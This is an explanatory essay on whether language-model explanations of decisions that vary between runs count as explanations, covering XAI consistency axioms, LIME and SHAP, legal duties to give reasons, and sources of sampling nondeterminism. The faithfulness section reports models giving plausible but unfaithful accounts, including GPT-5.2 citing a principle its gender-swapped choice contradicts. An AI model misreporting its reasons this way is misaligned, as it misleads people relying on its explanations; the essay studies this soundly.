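# Determinism and explanation quality: can a justification that changes from run to run count as an explanation?

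## What does it mean for an explanation to be deterministic?

A procedure is deterministic when the same input always produces the same output. Explainable AI is the branch of computer science that tries to make the decisions of AI systems understandable to people. Many of its tools are algorithms that compute something from the model under study, such as a score for how much each part of the input influenced the output. Organisations now also ask large language models to write explanations in prose. In normal use, these models are not deterministic. A model that receives the same request twice will often write two different texts, and sometimes the reasons differ as well as the wording.

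Suppose a bank uses a classifier, a program that sorts loan applications into "approve" and "refuse". Nobody retrains or adjusts it, and the same application always gets the same result. It refuses one applicant. A bank employee gives a language model the application and the decision, asks why the classifier refused the loan, and then repeats the identical request nine more times. All ten texts differ in wording, and they also differ in the reasons they cite:

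| Number of texts | Factors cited | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | income and debt | income |
| 3 | income and debt | debt |
| 2 | income and length of employment | length of employment |

In practice the applicant would receive one of the ten and never see the others.

This bank is imaginary, but researchers have built close counterparts. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, Arunkumar V (2026) had 20 language models explain why fixed rule systems denied a request. These systems included US eligibility rules for food assistance, public housing and student aid. Each model answered each prompt five times. Because the rules are explicit, Arunkumar V could compute exactly which facts were enough to cause each denial, which is much harder to do with an opaque credit model.

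### The explanation method as a function

An explanandum is the thing to be explained. *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* (Freiesleben and König, 2023) blames much of the confusion in the field on researchers who leave it unclear. One of the paper's distinctions, applied to loans, separates why the classifier predicted a default from why this applicant would default. Low income might be the reason the applicant would miss payments even if the classifier relied mostly on debt. In the loan example, the explanandum is the classifier's decision on this one application.

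Terms for the rest vary. The *XAI Handbook* (2021) reserves "explanation" for the process of explaining and calls the output the "explanans". Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying VXAI*, adopt that vocabulary and treat the process as a mathematical function from explanandum to explanans. In plainer words, an explanation method takes in a decision and returns an explanation:

e = f(M, x, y)

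Here M is the model that made the decision, x is the input, y is the decision and e is the explanation. An explanation method f is deterministic if it always returns the same e for any given M, x and y. A formula that computes influence scores with fixed arithmetic and no random steps is deterministic. A language model that samples its words is not, because the same M, x and y give a probability distribution over possible texts, P(e | M, x, y), and each request draws one text from it.

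Whether a system passes this test depends partly on what counts as its input. Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stochastic CHAOS* that a language model on a shared server processes many people's requests together, and that the other requests can slightly alter the arithmetic behind one user's answer. An engineer who counts the whole server's state as input could correctly call the system deterministic, even though a user who sends the same prompt twice can still get different answers. Joshi and colleagues take the user's view that identical prompts should produce identical outputs, whatever else the server is doing. This view also suits a loan applicant, who cannot see the server. The wording of the prompt and the version of the language model are part of f, so a bank that changes either has switched to a different explanation method.

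### How a language model writes the text

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the step until the model produces a special end token, as *AdaSD* (2025) describes. It can always pick the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding, or make a weighted random draw, with a setting called temperature controlling how random the draw is. Suppose a text has reached "The main reason for the refusal was the applicant's", and the model gives "income" a probability of 0.5, "debt" 0.3 and "employment" 0.2. The sentences that follow will probably elaborate on whichever word is picked, so one draw can determine the content of the whole explanation.

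The probability of a complete text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, a standard decomposition that *Beyond Tokens* (2026) sets out. Exact repetition is therefore rare even when every token is highly probable. If each token in a 100-token text had a 95% chance of coming up, the chance of getting the same text again would be 0.95 to the power of 100, or about 0.6%. So it is unremarkable that the ten texts are worded differently, but their disagreement over debt and employment is harder to dismiss.

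### Explanation and justification

A reader can take any of the ten texts as an account of how the classifier reached the refusal, or as an argument that refusing was right. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, calls such an argument a "justification", which shows why a decision is good and need not describe how it was reached.

Philosophers make a similar distinction for human action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) gives the example of a finance minister who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. One reason in favour of the tax is that it will reduce child obesity. But a corrupt minister might introduce it to help her husband's low-sugar drinks company, and then the obesity argument supports the tax without explaining why she introduced it. Similarly, if a classifier refused a loan applicant because of a postcode, but the bank's lending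 policy would have supported refusal because of debt, then a text that cites debt is a decent justification but a false explanation.

*The human-AI relationship in decision-making* (2021) notes that some authors treat "explanation" and "justification" as synonyms. People also disagree about which of the two a refused applicant needs. In *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, Górski (2026) argues that technical accounts of a credit score often don't help consumers understand it, and that a right to explanation only protects them if it includes a legal justification. The history of expert systems, the rule-based AI programs of earlier decades, gives this view some support. According to the literature review *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), developers found that restating a program's rules was inadequate and began to offer justifications, which researchers argued led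 to better adoption. But the review also warns that relying on justification can turn into persuasion.

The distinction affects how much variation is acceptable. Two loan officers could defend the same refusal with different arguments and both be right. Accounts of how the classifier reached its result can vary less, because the classifier performed a single computation, and length of employment either affected the result or did not.

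Even here, the phrase "main reason" is somewhat ambiguous. *Necessary or Sufficient?* (Pawar, Ramanayake et al., 2026) tested two readings of it on language models that matched clients with financial advisors. A factor is necessary to the extent that changing it changes the decision, and sufficient to the extent that keeping it while masking the other client details preserves the decision. Rankings of each model's cited factors by these two measures agreed only weakly, with correlations between 0.18 and 0.35 (1 is perfect agreement). So the five texts that put income first and the three that put debt first might, in principle, both be right under different readings of "main".

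### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it reports what actually produced the decision, and plausible to the degree that it convinces a human reader. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, show how much the two can differ with an imaginary system that highlights the words supposedly behind a model's answer. It highlights random content words when the answer is correct and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Users would soon trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights and do better at their task, although the highlights reveal nothing about the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that neither human ratings nor human performance can measure faithfulness. They add that the arrangement in the loan example, where a separate component writes prose about another model's decision, favours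 plausibility and does not guarantee faithfulness.

*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) describes a credit-risk case in which the researchers gave a small language model computed influence scores and told it to translate them into prose. For one applicant, the scores showed that income and the purpose of the loan had lowered the estimated risk. That conflicted with the language model's general associations about credit, and it wrote an explanation based on those associations instead of the scores. A reader without the scores would have had no reason to doubt the explanation.

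Researchers cannot directly compare a neural network's reasoning with a written explanation, so they measure faithfulness indirectly. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) start from the idea that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on similar inputs. They studied self-explanations, in which the model that made the decision also explains it. Other language models tried to predict the decisions, first without the explanation and then with it. Across 18 models, access to the explanation removed a net 11% to 37% of the prediction errors. But 5% to 15% of the explanations led every predictor to the wrong answer. In one such case, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was told that doing nothing would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. It chose to do nothing and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers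 swapped the genders, it swerved, which shows that the principle, though plausible, did not govern its choice.

A faithful explanation can still mislead someone who relies on it. In one of Arunkumar V's public housing cases, the applicant had assets above the $100,000 limit and also owned a suitable home, either of which was enough for a denial. The language model's explanation cited only the assets. That reason was true, but an applicant who reduced their assets and reapplied would be denied again because of the home. Among 17,859 explanations that gave at least one true reason in full, Arunkumar V found that for 37%, no change to the cited facts would have reversed the decision. In the housing case, if a second run had cited only the home, the two explanations would both have been true but would have had no reason in common.

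### Exact wording, content and distribution

"The same explanation" can mean several things. Joshi and colleagues distinguish three goals for language model output, which, with small changes, also apply to explanations.

Exact reproducibility means that repeating the request returns the same text, character for character. This is determinism of f in the strict sense.

Reproducibility of content means that repeating the request returns the same claims, possibly in different words. If c(e) is the set of claims in a text e, then f may return different texts as long as c(e) stays the same. *Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone* (2026) similarly defines the reproducibility of explanations by how much the features they cite overlap from run to run.

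Reproducibility of distribution is weaker still, requiring only that the texts come from a fixed distribution, P(e | M, x, y). Single texts may contain different claims, but repeated batches of requests return the same claims in the same proportions.

A method with exact reproducibility also has the other two kinds, and one with reproducible content also has a reproducible distribution of claims. The reverse does not hold, and in practice wording can vary much more than content. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026) reports a test in which 500 questions about texts were run 50 times each. Depending on the workload, the outputs differed as strings in about 1% to 7% of cases, yet a language model acting as judge found the answers equivalent more than 99% of the time. For the same reason, *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (Atil, Aykent and colleagues,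 2024) reports separate agreement rates for the raw output and the answer extracted from it. Both papers deal with answers to set questions, and an open request for reasons leaves more room for the content to change.

The ten loan texts fail exact reproducibility because no two have the same wording. They also fail reproducibility of content. A reader who ignores the ranking of reasons could say that eight of them agree, because those eight cite income and debt. The other two cite length of employment instead of debt, so the ten texts differ whenever the full set of factors is compared.

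One batch can't show whether the explanations satisfy reproducibility of distribution. The employee would have to make more requests and see whether the proportions stayed at roughly five, three and two in ten. Even if the true probabilities stayed at exactly 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, a second set of ten would split 5–3–2 only about 9% of the time. Larger batches would give a better answer, but they would require many requests about a single refusal.

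### When the decision is random too

In the loan example, only the explainer is random. The classifier would refuse this application every time, so all ten texts explain the same decision, and any variation among them comes from the language model that wrote them. In principle, someone could check each text against the classifier.

If the bank drops the classifier and has a language model make the decision as well, the same application might be refused on one run and approved on the next. In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) observe that a model's outputs and self-explanations can both vary across runs on the same input, and they argue that a single run is not definitive evidence of faithfulness. Two explanations might differ because they concern different decisions, because the model reached the same decision by different routes, or because the explaining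 step introduced the difference.

Some tests of explanations stop working when the model is nondeterministic. One such test is to ask a language model what change to the input would have altered its answer, then compare its reply with what it does on changed inputs. *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) points out that this is sound only if the model is deterministic. The bank's model might refuse an applicant, state that a higher income would have led to approval, and then approve the application with the higher income. If so, the approval might be due to the income or to chance, and to tell which, one would need to know how often the model approves each version.

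Researchers disagree about how much this randomness matters. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) treats it as disqualifying for consequential decisions such as allocating capital, where the answer must stay the same from day to day and an independent party must be able to reconstruct it. Joshi and colleagues hold that forcing a single output hides uncertainty that users should see, and that stable distributions and stable meaning are better goals. For the refused applicant, the question is whether a text can count as an explanation of a decision if repeating the request might have returned different reasons and, if it can, what must be true before the applicant is entitled to rely on it.

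## Who requires explanations to be reproducible, and what do they require?

The bank's ten texts break a rule that comes from research on how to judge explanation methods. Several frameworks in that research include some version of the identity requirement, under which identical inputs must receive identical explanations. Most of them call it "consistency", but since the 1990s researchers have used that word for quite different demands, some of them unrelated to asking the same question twice. Legislators and courts also require decisions to be explained, but their requirements mostly concern whether the reasons are accurate.

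### From extracted rules to an axiom

In the 1990s, researchers tried to make neural networks understandable by extracting if-then rules from them. Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995), in *Survey and Critique of Techniques for Extracting Rules from Trained Artificial Neural Networks*, listed consistency among the qualities of a good rule set. They considered rules consistent if retraining the network in a different session produced rules that classified unseen examples the same way, even if the two rule sets looked quite different.

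In *Perturbation-Based Explanations of Prediction Models*, Robnik-Šikonja and Bohanec (2018) applied the term "consistency" to explanations of single predictions. They defined it as how similar the explanations are for different models that have learned the same task and make similar predictions. This still compares models, but now the explanations themselves have to match.

The version that bears on the bank's ten texts appeared in the same year, in a master's thesis. Honegger (2018), in *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms*, wanted a way to compare explanation methods without running user studies, and proposed three axioms. The identity axiom reads "Identical objects must have identical explanations". A separability axiom adds that different objects can't have identical explanations, and a stability axiom that similar objects must have similar ones. An "object" is one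 row of data together with the model's prediction for it, and an "explanation" is a list of scores for how much each feature contributed. In symbols, identity says

d(x_a, x_b) = 0 ⟹ d(ε_a, ε_b) = 0

where x_a and x_b are two objects, ε_a and ε_b are their explanations, and d measures the distance between two things. If the objects do not differ at all, the explanations may not differ either. The model stays fixed throughout, so the axiom tests only the explanation method.

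Honegger supports the axiom with an example. A model values a house at 20,000 above the average. On the first run, the explanation method attributes 10,000 of this to the size of the house and 10,000 to its pool. On the second, it attributes 15,000 to the location and 5,000 to the garage. The user can no longer tell why the house is expensive. Honegger also makes the stronger claim that a method with this kind of randomness "cannot possibly be accurate".

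The complaint about confusion is convincing for that house, but the claim about accuracy goes too far. If the pool's true contribution is a single number, two different scores can't both be exactly right, but both can be close. A kitchen scale that shows 501 grams and then 499 is accurate enough for baking. The identity axiom doesn't account for the size of the difference, so a one-dollar discrepancy violates it just as much as a complete change of reasons. A method with the opposite fault, giving every house the same explanation, would satisfy it.

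### What later frameworks mean by "consistency"

Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, reviewed 361 papers on explaining machine learning models, published between 2014 and 2020. They also listed twelve properties of a good explanation, which they call the Co-12 because every name begins with "Co". One of these is consistency, whose key idea is "Identical inputs should have identical explanations", which is nearly Honegger's wording. The full definition requires the explanation method to be both deterministic and "implementation-invariant", meaning that two models with the same outputs for all inputs should get the same explanations. For the second requirement, they cite Robnik-Šikonja and Bohanec, among others.

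A method can meet one of these demands and fail another, and the demand for matching explanations across different models can conflict with faithfulness. Suppose a bank has two classifiers that agree on almost every real applicant, but one relies on debt and the other on postcode, which correlates with debt in this town. A faithful explanation method should explain the two differently, and a test that rewards matching explanations would penalise it. The strict wording in the Co-12 avoids most of the problem, because two models that agree on *all* inputs, including invented ones where only the postcode changes, can't depend on the postcode differently. Robnik-Šikonja and Bohanec's condition doesn't avoid it, because it requires only that the models' predictions be similar.

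Dembinsky and colleagues, whose 2025 review sorts evaluation metrics for explainable AI into a framework called VXAI, use a narrower definition that does not mention other models. They call an explanation method consistent if it produces "stable explanantia across repeated evaluations", where explanantia are the method's outputs. The main test reruns the method on the same input and model, and they note that only nondeterministic methods need it. A second test changes the method's settings and checks whether the explanations remain stable. The word "stable" leaves room for small differences.

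Other researchers interpret the requirement similarly. In *Local Universal Explainer (LUX)*, Bobek and Nalepa (2023) ask whether an explainer returns the same explanation for the same case on consecutive calls. In *Towards a Comprehensive Human-Centred Evaluation Framework for Explainable AI*, Donoso-Guzmán, Ooge and colleagues (2023) describe consistency as a measure of how random the explanation method is. Their framework treats consistency as a quality of the method, separate from qualities of the individual explanation such as correctness and size. That seems right, because detecting inconsistency requires comparing more than one explanation.

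| Source | What changes between the explanations compared | What must stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Andrews, Diederich and Tickle | the training session | how the extracted rules classify new cases |
| Robnik-Šikonja and Bohanec | the model, if predictions are similar | the explanation |
| Honegger | nothing | every feature score, exactly |
| Nauta and colleagues | nothing, or the model if all outputs are identical | the explanation |
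| Dembinsky and colleagues | nothing, or the method's settings | the explanation, approximately |

The bank's ten texts fail Honegger's version of the requirement and the half of the Co-12 version that requires determinism. They would also fail the VXAI version, unless a change in the stated reason from debt to length of employment counts as "stable". The two older definitions do not apply, because the bank has only one classifier and does not retrain it.

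### Why LIME gives different answers

Language models did not introduce randomness into explanation. One of the best-known explanation methods, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published in 2016, depends on random numbers. It produces a feature attribution, a score for the influence of each part of the input, and it works with any model because it only needs to observe inputs and outputs. Honegger breaks the procedure into five steps, which for the refused loan would run as follows:

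1. The user selects the decision to be explained, here the refusal.
2. LIME creates many artificial applicants by randomly altering the data, and obtains the classifier's output for each of them.
3. It gives each artificial applicant a weight, which is higher the more closely they resemble the real one.
4. It fits a simple model, such as a linear regression, to these weighted examples.
5. It reads the explanation off the simple model. If the regression puts a large coefficient on income, income counts as an important reason.

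The assumption behind this is that a complicated model may look simple close up, in the way that a short stretch of a curve looks straight. For a linear regression, the fourth step amounts to choosing the coefficients β that make this sum as small as possible:

Σ wᵢ (M(zᵢ) − β₀ − β · zᵢ)²

Here zᵢ is an artificial applicant, wᵢ is its weight in the sum and M(zᵢ) is the classifier's output for it. The classifier and the fitting procedure are both deterministic, but LIME draws the zᵢ at random, so each run sums different terms and different coefficients minimise the sum.

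How much the coefficients change from run to run depends on the classifier. If its output followed a straight line around this applicant, an ordinary regression would recover the same line from any adequate sample. The more the output curves, the more the best-fitting line depends on which points LIME draws.

Suppose, for example, that with an unlimited number of artificial applicants LIME would give income a score of 0.40 and debt a score of 0.37, and that in an ordinary run each score has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.03. Debt would then replace income as the main reason in about 24% of runs. Quadrupling the number of artificial applicants would halve the typical error and reduce this to about 8%. More computation therefore makes the ranking steadier, but a great deal is needed when two factors matter almost equally.

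Honegger notes that the user's choices of neighbourhood size, distance measure and number of sampled points also heavily influence the result. Two analysts who chose different settings could each get perfectly repeatable explanations from LIME and still disagree.

Bobek and Nalepa found the same kind of variation in methods that explain a decision with an if-then rule. These methods also generate artificial data, and five consecutive runs on the same case and dataset gave different explanations. Bobek and Nalepa had an interest in showing this weakness, because they were presenting a rival method that limits the use of generated data. But the cause they identify is the same as in LIME.

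### How LIME and SHAP fared in tests

Honegger compared LIME with SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations), which uses a formula from game theory for dividing a payout fairly among cooperating players. The features are the players, and the payout is the difference between the model's prediction for a given case and its average prediction. If the model predicts a price of 600,000 for a particular house and its average prediction is 500,000, SHAP might attribute 80,000 to the location, 40,000 to the size, and −20,000 to the poor condition. A feature's share is a weighted average of how much adding that feature changes the prediction, taken over every possible combination of the other features.

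This definition involves no randomness, but the number of combinations doubles with every added feature and passes 500,000 at 19 features. A version called Tree SHAP avoids this problem for models built from decision trees. For other models, software usually has to approximate, often by sampling some of the combinations, which can introduce randomness.

The first experiment used a tree-based model that predicted house prices in the Seattle area. Honegger requested repeated explanations for the 5,355 houses in the test set. LIME broke the identity axiom for every house, and Tree SHAP never did. Two further experiments used models that predicted failures of machine components. LIME broke the axiom in all 218,115 cases in one and all 5,456 in the other, and SHAP never did. The last experiment used a neural network, for which the fast Tree SHAP does not work. A single SHAP explanation took more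 than five minutes on an ordinary computer, whereas a LIME explanation took several seconds.

A user can make LIME repeat its explanations by fixing its seed, the number that starts a computer's random number generator. With the same seed, LIME draws the same artificial applicants and returns the same scores, so the 5,355 failures would disappear. But under Honegger's rules, a method still violates the axiom if a user has to fix a seed to get the same explanation.

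There is a good case for this strictness. If the explanation lists income first under seed 7 and debt first under seed 8, fixing the seed at 7 determines which version the applicant reads but gives no reason to prefer it. It also hides the uncertainty from the applicant without reducing it. An auditor might still want the seed on record to regenerate the exact explanation the applicant received and check what was done, though this would not help them judge whether the explanation was good.

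A failure rate of 100% sounds damning, but it only shows that the scores were never exactly equal. Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness via Explanation Quality*, measured how far apart they were. Their formula for inconsistency is

(1/m) Σⱼ ‖E₀(x, f) − Eⱼ(x, f)‖₁

In their notation, f is the model being explained, x is the input, E₀ is the explanation from a first run, and E₁ to Eₘ are the explanations from m further runs with different seeds. The double bars with the subscript 1 mean adding up the differences between the two scores for each feature, ignoring their signs.

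Suppose a first run gives income, debt and employment scores of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A second run gives 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and a third gives 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. Their distances from the first run are 0.2 and 0.4, so the inconsistency is the average, 0.3. A deterministic method has an inconsistency of zero. The formula compares every later run with the first, so an unusual first run can make a fairly steady method look erratic.

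Dai and colleagues applied this to six explanation methods on three datasets, covering credit, student performance and criminal reoffending, with five reruns per case. LIME's inconsistency was very low. Only MAPLE, another method that builds a simple local model, often had larger values. The data and models differed from Honegger's, but the two results are compatible, because LIME can fail a test of exact equality every time even if its scores barely change.

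Dai and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether explanations are worse for some groups of people than for others. They imagine a doctor who requests an explanation several times and uses it only if the answers agree. If explanations varied more for women than for men, the doctor would rely on them less often for women. In 36 comparisons of consistency between groups, they found one statistically significant difference, for LIME on the credit data, which could easily be chance given so many comparisons. Still, it is sensible for the doctor to treat variation as evidence about how far to trust an explanation.

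Researchers therefore accepted random procedures as explanation methods well before anyone asked language models to explain decisions. They criticised the randomness, measured it and built alternatives, but still called LIME an explanation method. Even Honegger, who considered LIME's violation of the identity axiom its greatest weakness, thought approximations like LIME's would probably be good enough for most practical applications. He recommended treating the axioms as matters of degree. In the review by Dembinsky and colleagues, only two of 41 groups of metrics mainly assess consistency, while 18 directly assess fidelity to the model.

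Someone who rejects a language model's explanation only because a second request would give a different one should, to be consistent, reject LIME as well. But LIME's scores scatter around a value defined by its settings, and larger samples bring them closer to it. The bank's language model has no formula that defines such a value, and averaging ten of its letters does not produce a letter closer to the truth. The rerun test is also largely untried on prose. Dembinsky and colleagues thought it could be extended to natural-language explanations but found no published example, and measures designed for text are more recent.

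### The case for making everything deterministic

Leventi-Peetz and Östreich, of Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, argue in *Deep Learning Reproducibility and Explainable AI (XAI)* (2022) that the model itself should be reproducible, not just the explanation method. Training it again from the same code and data should give the same model. When a model helps to diagnose patients or decides whether a car should brake, they argue, people must be able to verify and understand its decisions at every stage. Without reproducibility, they see no basis for trusting a model or interpreting its results causally. People also can't reproduce explanations of a model's results unless they can reproduce the model.

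They tested how far this is possible with networks that classify photographs, using Grad-CAM to colour the regions of each image that contributed most to the result. They trained a small network to tell cats from dogs, fixing all the random seeds and switching on the software's deterministic options. Repeated training on any one machine gave the same network and the same coloured maps. On different hardware, the same code produced networks with similar accuracy, 84.9% and 83.6%, but completely different internal parameters. For the same photograph of a chow, a fluffy breed of dog, one network correctly classified it as a dog with 88% confidence, the other classified it as a cat with 76% confidence, and their maps differed.

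Deterministic training could also be slower. For a second network, which had more layers but fewer parameters, it took about 52 seconds per pass through the data on one machine's main processor, compared with about 18 seconds for ordinary training on a graphics card. To make training deterministic on the graphics card, Leventi-Peetz and Östreich had to change the design so much that little of the original network was left.

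These results are a strong argument for recording hardware and software along with the code, but weaker evidence against explanations that vary, because the two networks disagreed about the animal and a faithful method should have explained them differently. The variation came from training, and Grad-CAM gave repeatable maps once a network was trained. Leventi-Peetz and Östreich also ran two large networks trained by other researchers, which gave practically identical results on every machine. A bank that wants to reproduce a refusal would therefore do better to keep the trained classifier than to retrain it. That would preserve the decision, but a language model asked to explain it could still write a different letter on each run.

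### What the law asks for

Banks have to comply with laws on giving reasons, but not with Co-12 or VXAI. For each law, the question is whether it requires accurate and specific reasons, a stored record, or the ability to generate the explanation again.

The most detailed of these rules is Regulation B, which implements the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act. A lender that refuses an applicant must provide a statement of reasons, either with the refusal or on request. The statement "must be specific and indicate the principal reason(s) for the adverse action". Saying that the applicant failed to reach the required score is not enough. The official commentary adds that the reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". Regulation B therefore requires faithfulness. An argument that would have justified the refusal but played no part in it does not comply.

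For consumer credit, Regulation B also generally requires the lender to keep the application, the information used to evaluate it and the statement of reasons for 25 months after notifying the applicant. The lender does not have to be able to reproduce the statement by rerunning the same software.

The commentary even allows a lender that uses a scoring system to choose the reasons in more than one way. The lender may name the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of people who only just passed, or below the average of all applicants. These methods can give different answers. Suppose an applicant gets 20 points for income and 15 for debt. People who only just passed average 30 and 22, so by the first method the larger shortfall is in income. All applicants average 31 and 30, so by the second it is in debt. Two lenders with the same scoring system could therefore give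 the same person different main reasons, and both would be following the commentary.

In the European Union, the leading judgment is the Court of Justice's February 2025 decision in C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth 10 euros a month because of an automated credit assessment. The General Data Protection Regulation gives people in this position a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation, in a form she could understand, of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data to reach the result. Giving her a complex formula would not meet this requirement, but telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result might.

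The words "actually applied" again require the explanation to be faithful. The Court also ruled that a company that refuses to disclose details because they are trade secrets must give them to the data protection authority or the court, which then decides how much the customer may see. This allows an independent body to examine the information behind the explanation. But the judgment does not specify how long a company must store an explanation or require a second request to produce the same text.

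Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers some decisions that a human makes with the help of an AI system, as well as fully automated ones. It applies to most of the uses the Act lists as high-risk, including assessing people's creditworthiness. People can demand "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and of the main elements of the decision if it significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation that uses the system, which for a credit decision would be the bank, must provide the explanation. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right.

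Under the Act's original timetable, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main rules on high-risk systems of this kind to December 2027 at the latest. The proposal would not postpone Article 86, but it would postpone the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk. The right to an explanation would then be formally in force, with some doubt about whom it covers.

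Article 86 does not explicitly mention accuracy, although an explanation that misdescribed the system's role could hardly be meaningful. It does not require explanations to be stored or generated again. Other articles require high-risk systems to log their operation automatically, and the organisations that use them to keep the logs for at least six months. These logs could help someone check an explanation later, but they would not necessarily contain the explanation itself.

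None of these laws requires an explanation to be identical from run to run. The bank does not break Regulation B just because another request would have produced different wording, as long as the text it sends the applicant is accurate and specific and it keeps a copy. But the duty to be accurate limits how much the contents can vary. If the classifier never considered length of employment, the two texts that cite it violate Regulation B, however often the language model repeats them. To find that out, an examiner would need access to the classifier and the applicant's data, because regenerating the letter would not show which factors the classifier considered.

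Two American judges have drawn opposite lessons from variation in chatbots' answers. In *Matter of Weber* (2024), a New York court put the same investment question to Microsoft Copilot on three computers, got three slightly different figures, and took this as a reason to doubt the tool's reliability as evidence. In *United States v. Deleon* (2024), Judge Newsom of the federal appeals court in Atlanta repeatedly asked several chatbots what "physically restrained" means, and found the small variations reassuring because ordinary people would not all answer in the same words either. The judges' different conclusions fit the questions they asked, since an investment has one correct value and a common phrase has many acceptable definitions. Both opinions concern answers to questions, and neither judge was deciding whether a text that varies can explain a decision.

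## Why does a language model explain the same decision differently each time?

The court in *Matter of Weber* put the same question to all three computers, and the bank employee sent the same request ten times. Most variation between answers to the same request comes from the random draw that picks each token. Anyone who controls the software can switch the draw off, but smaller differences remain because computers round numbers as they calculate. Removing those differences takes special software and extra computing time. Customers of commercial models often can't switch off the draw or remove the rounding differences.

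### Sampling and temperature

Before picking a token, a language model gives every candidate a score. The softmax formula turns these scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, T is the temperature, and the sum runs over all candidates. Dividing by a small T increases the differences between scores, which gives the highest-scoring token a larger share of the probability.

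Suppose the text has again reached "The main reason for the refusal was the applicant's", and only three words can follow:

| Next word | Score | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | T = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| income | 2.00 | 50% | 66% | 100% |
| debt | 1.49 | 30% | 24% | 0% |
| employment | 1.08 | 20% | 10% | 0% |

At T = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the software skips it and takes the word with the highest score. In this example, two runs pick the same word 38% of the time at T = 1, 50% at T = 0.5 and 100% at T = 0.

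Switching to greedy decoding takes no extra computing time, though it can make long texts repetitive. All ten texts would now name income, so the bank would no longer see that half the probability had gone to other reasons. The model's preference for income would be no stronger at temperature zero than it was at one, because the scores are the same at every temperature.

Another option is to keep the random draw but make it repeatable. SGLang, an open-source program for running language models, lets users attach a seed to each request. According to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training*, the program uses the seed to generate a fixed set of noise values, adds them to the scores and picks the token with the highest total. The same seed always gives the same word. The noise is distributed so that, over many seeds, each token is picked as often as the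 softmax formula predicts, which here would be roughly the 50–30–20 split. This has the same weakness as fixing the seed in LIME, since the reason the applicant reads depends on an arbitrary number. It also works only if the model computes the same scores every time, which it doesn't on an ordinary server.

### Rounding at temperature zero

Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* describes responses at temperature zero as "mostly deterministic", with a small amount of variation still possible. The variation starts with rounding. Computers store only a limited number of digits for each value, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions.

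A computer that keeps only three significant digits would add 4 to 1,000, get 1,004 and round it to 1,000. Adding another 4 would give 1,000 again. If it added the two fours first, it would get 8, and 1,008 would round to 1,010. Real computers keep more digits but still round, and a language model performs an enormous number of additions. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025) gives an example of eight numbers that produce 102 different totals when added in different orders.

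Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, argues that the timing of parallel calculations does not change the order of addition when a language model generates text. Many engineers had assumed it did, because graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most language models, do many calculations at once and can add up the results in whatever order they finish. When the company's researchers repeated one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU, every result was identical to the last bit.

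They trace the variation to how busy the server is. To save time, a server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the software divides the additions among the processor's cores in whichever way is fastest for that batch size. With a large batch, each core can compute a whole sum alone, but with a small batch that would leave some cores idle, so the software may split a sum between several cores and then add their partial totals. The bank's prompt can therefore get slightly different scores at midday and at midnight.

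These differences only matter when two tokens are almost tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. In one run, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another run with the same prompt, "have" got 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so greedy decoding picked "have" instead, which could change everything after it.

Ties this close are rare. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) compared a small model's preferred tokens when it processed a text alone and in a batch of 32. The preferred token changed at 62 of 32,640 positions, or 0.19%, and in every case the top two scores were less than 0.05 apart. In the table above, income leads debt by 0.51, so rounding would almost certainly not reverse their order. But a letter contains many tokens, and if each had an independent 0.19% chance of changing,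 a 300-token letter would have about a 43% chance of at least one change.

In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests one at a time, ran them again on a busy server, and compared the responses token by token. The two versions typically matched for hundreds of tokens, but most pairs diverged almost immediately after the first mismatch.

In its main experiment, Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero to Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507, a large open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run). The model produced 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 began to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Most of the 80 versions must therefore result from later splits.

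Both birthplaces are correct because Queens is part of New York City. The experiment counted distinct texts, so it does not show how many made different claims. In the bank's letter, however, a near-tie between "income" and "debt" would change the stated reason.

### What identical text costs
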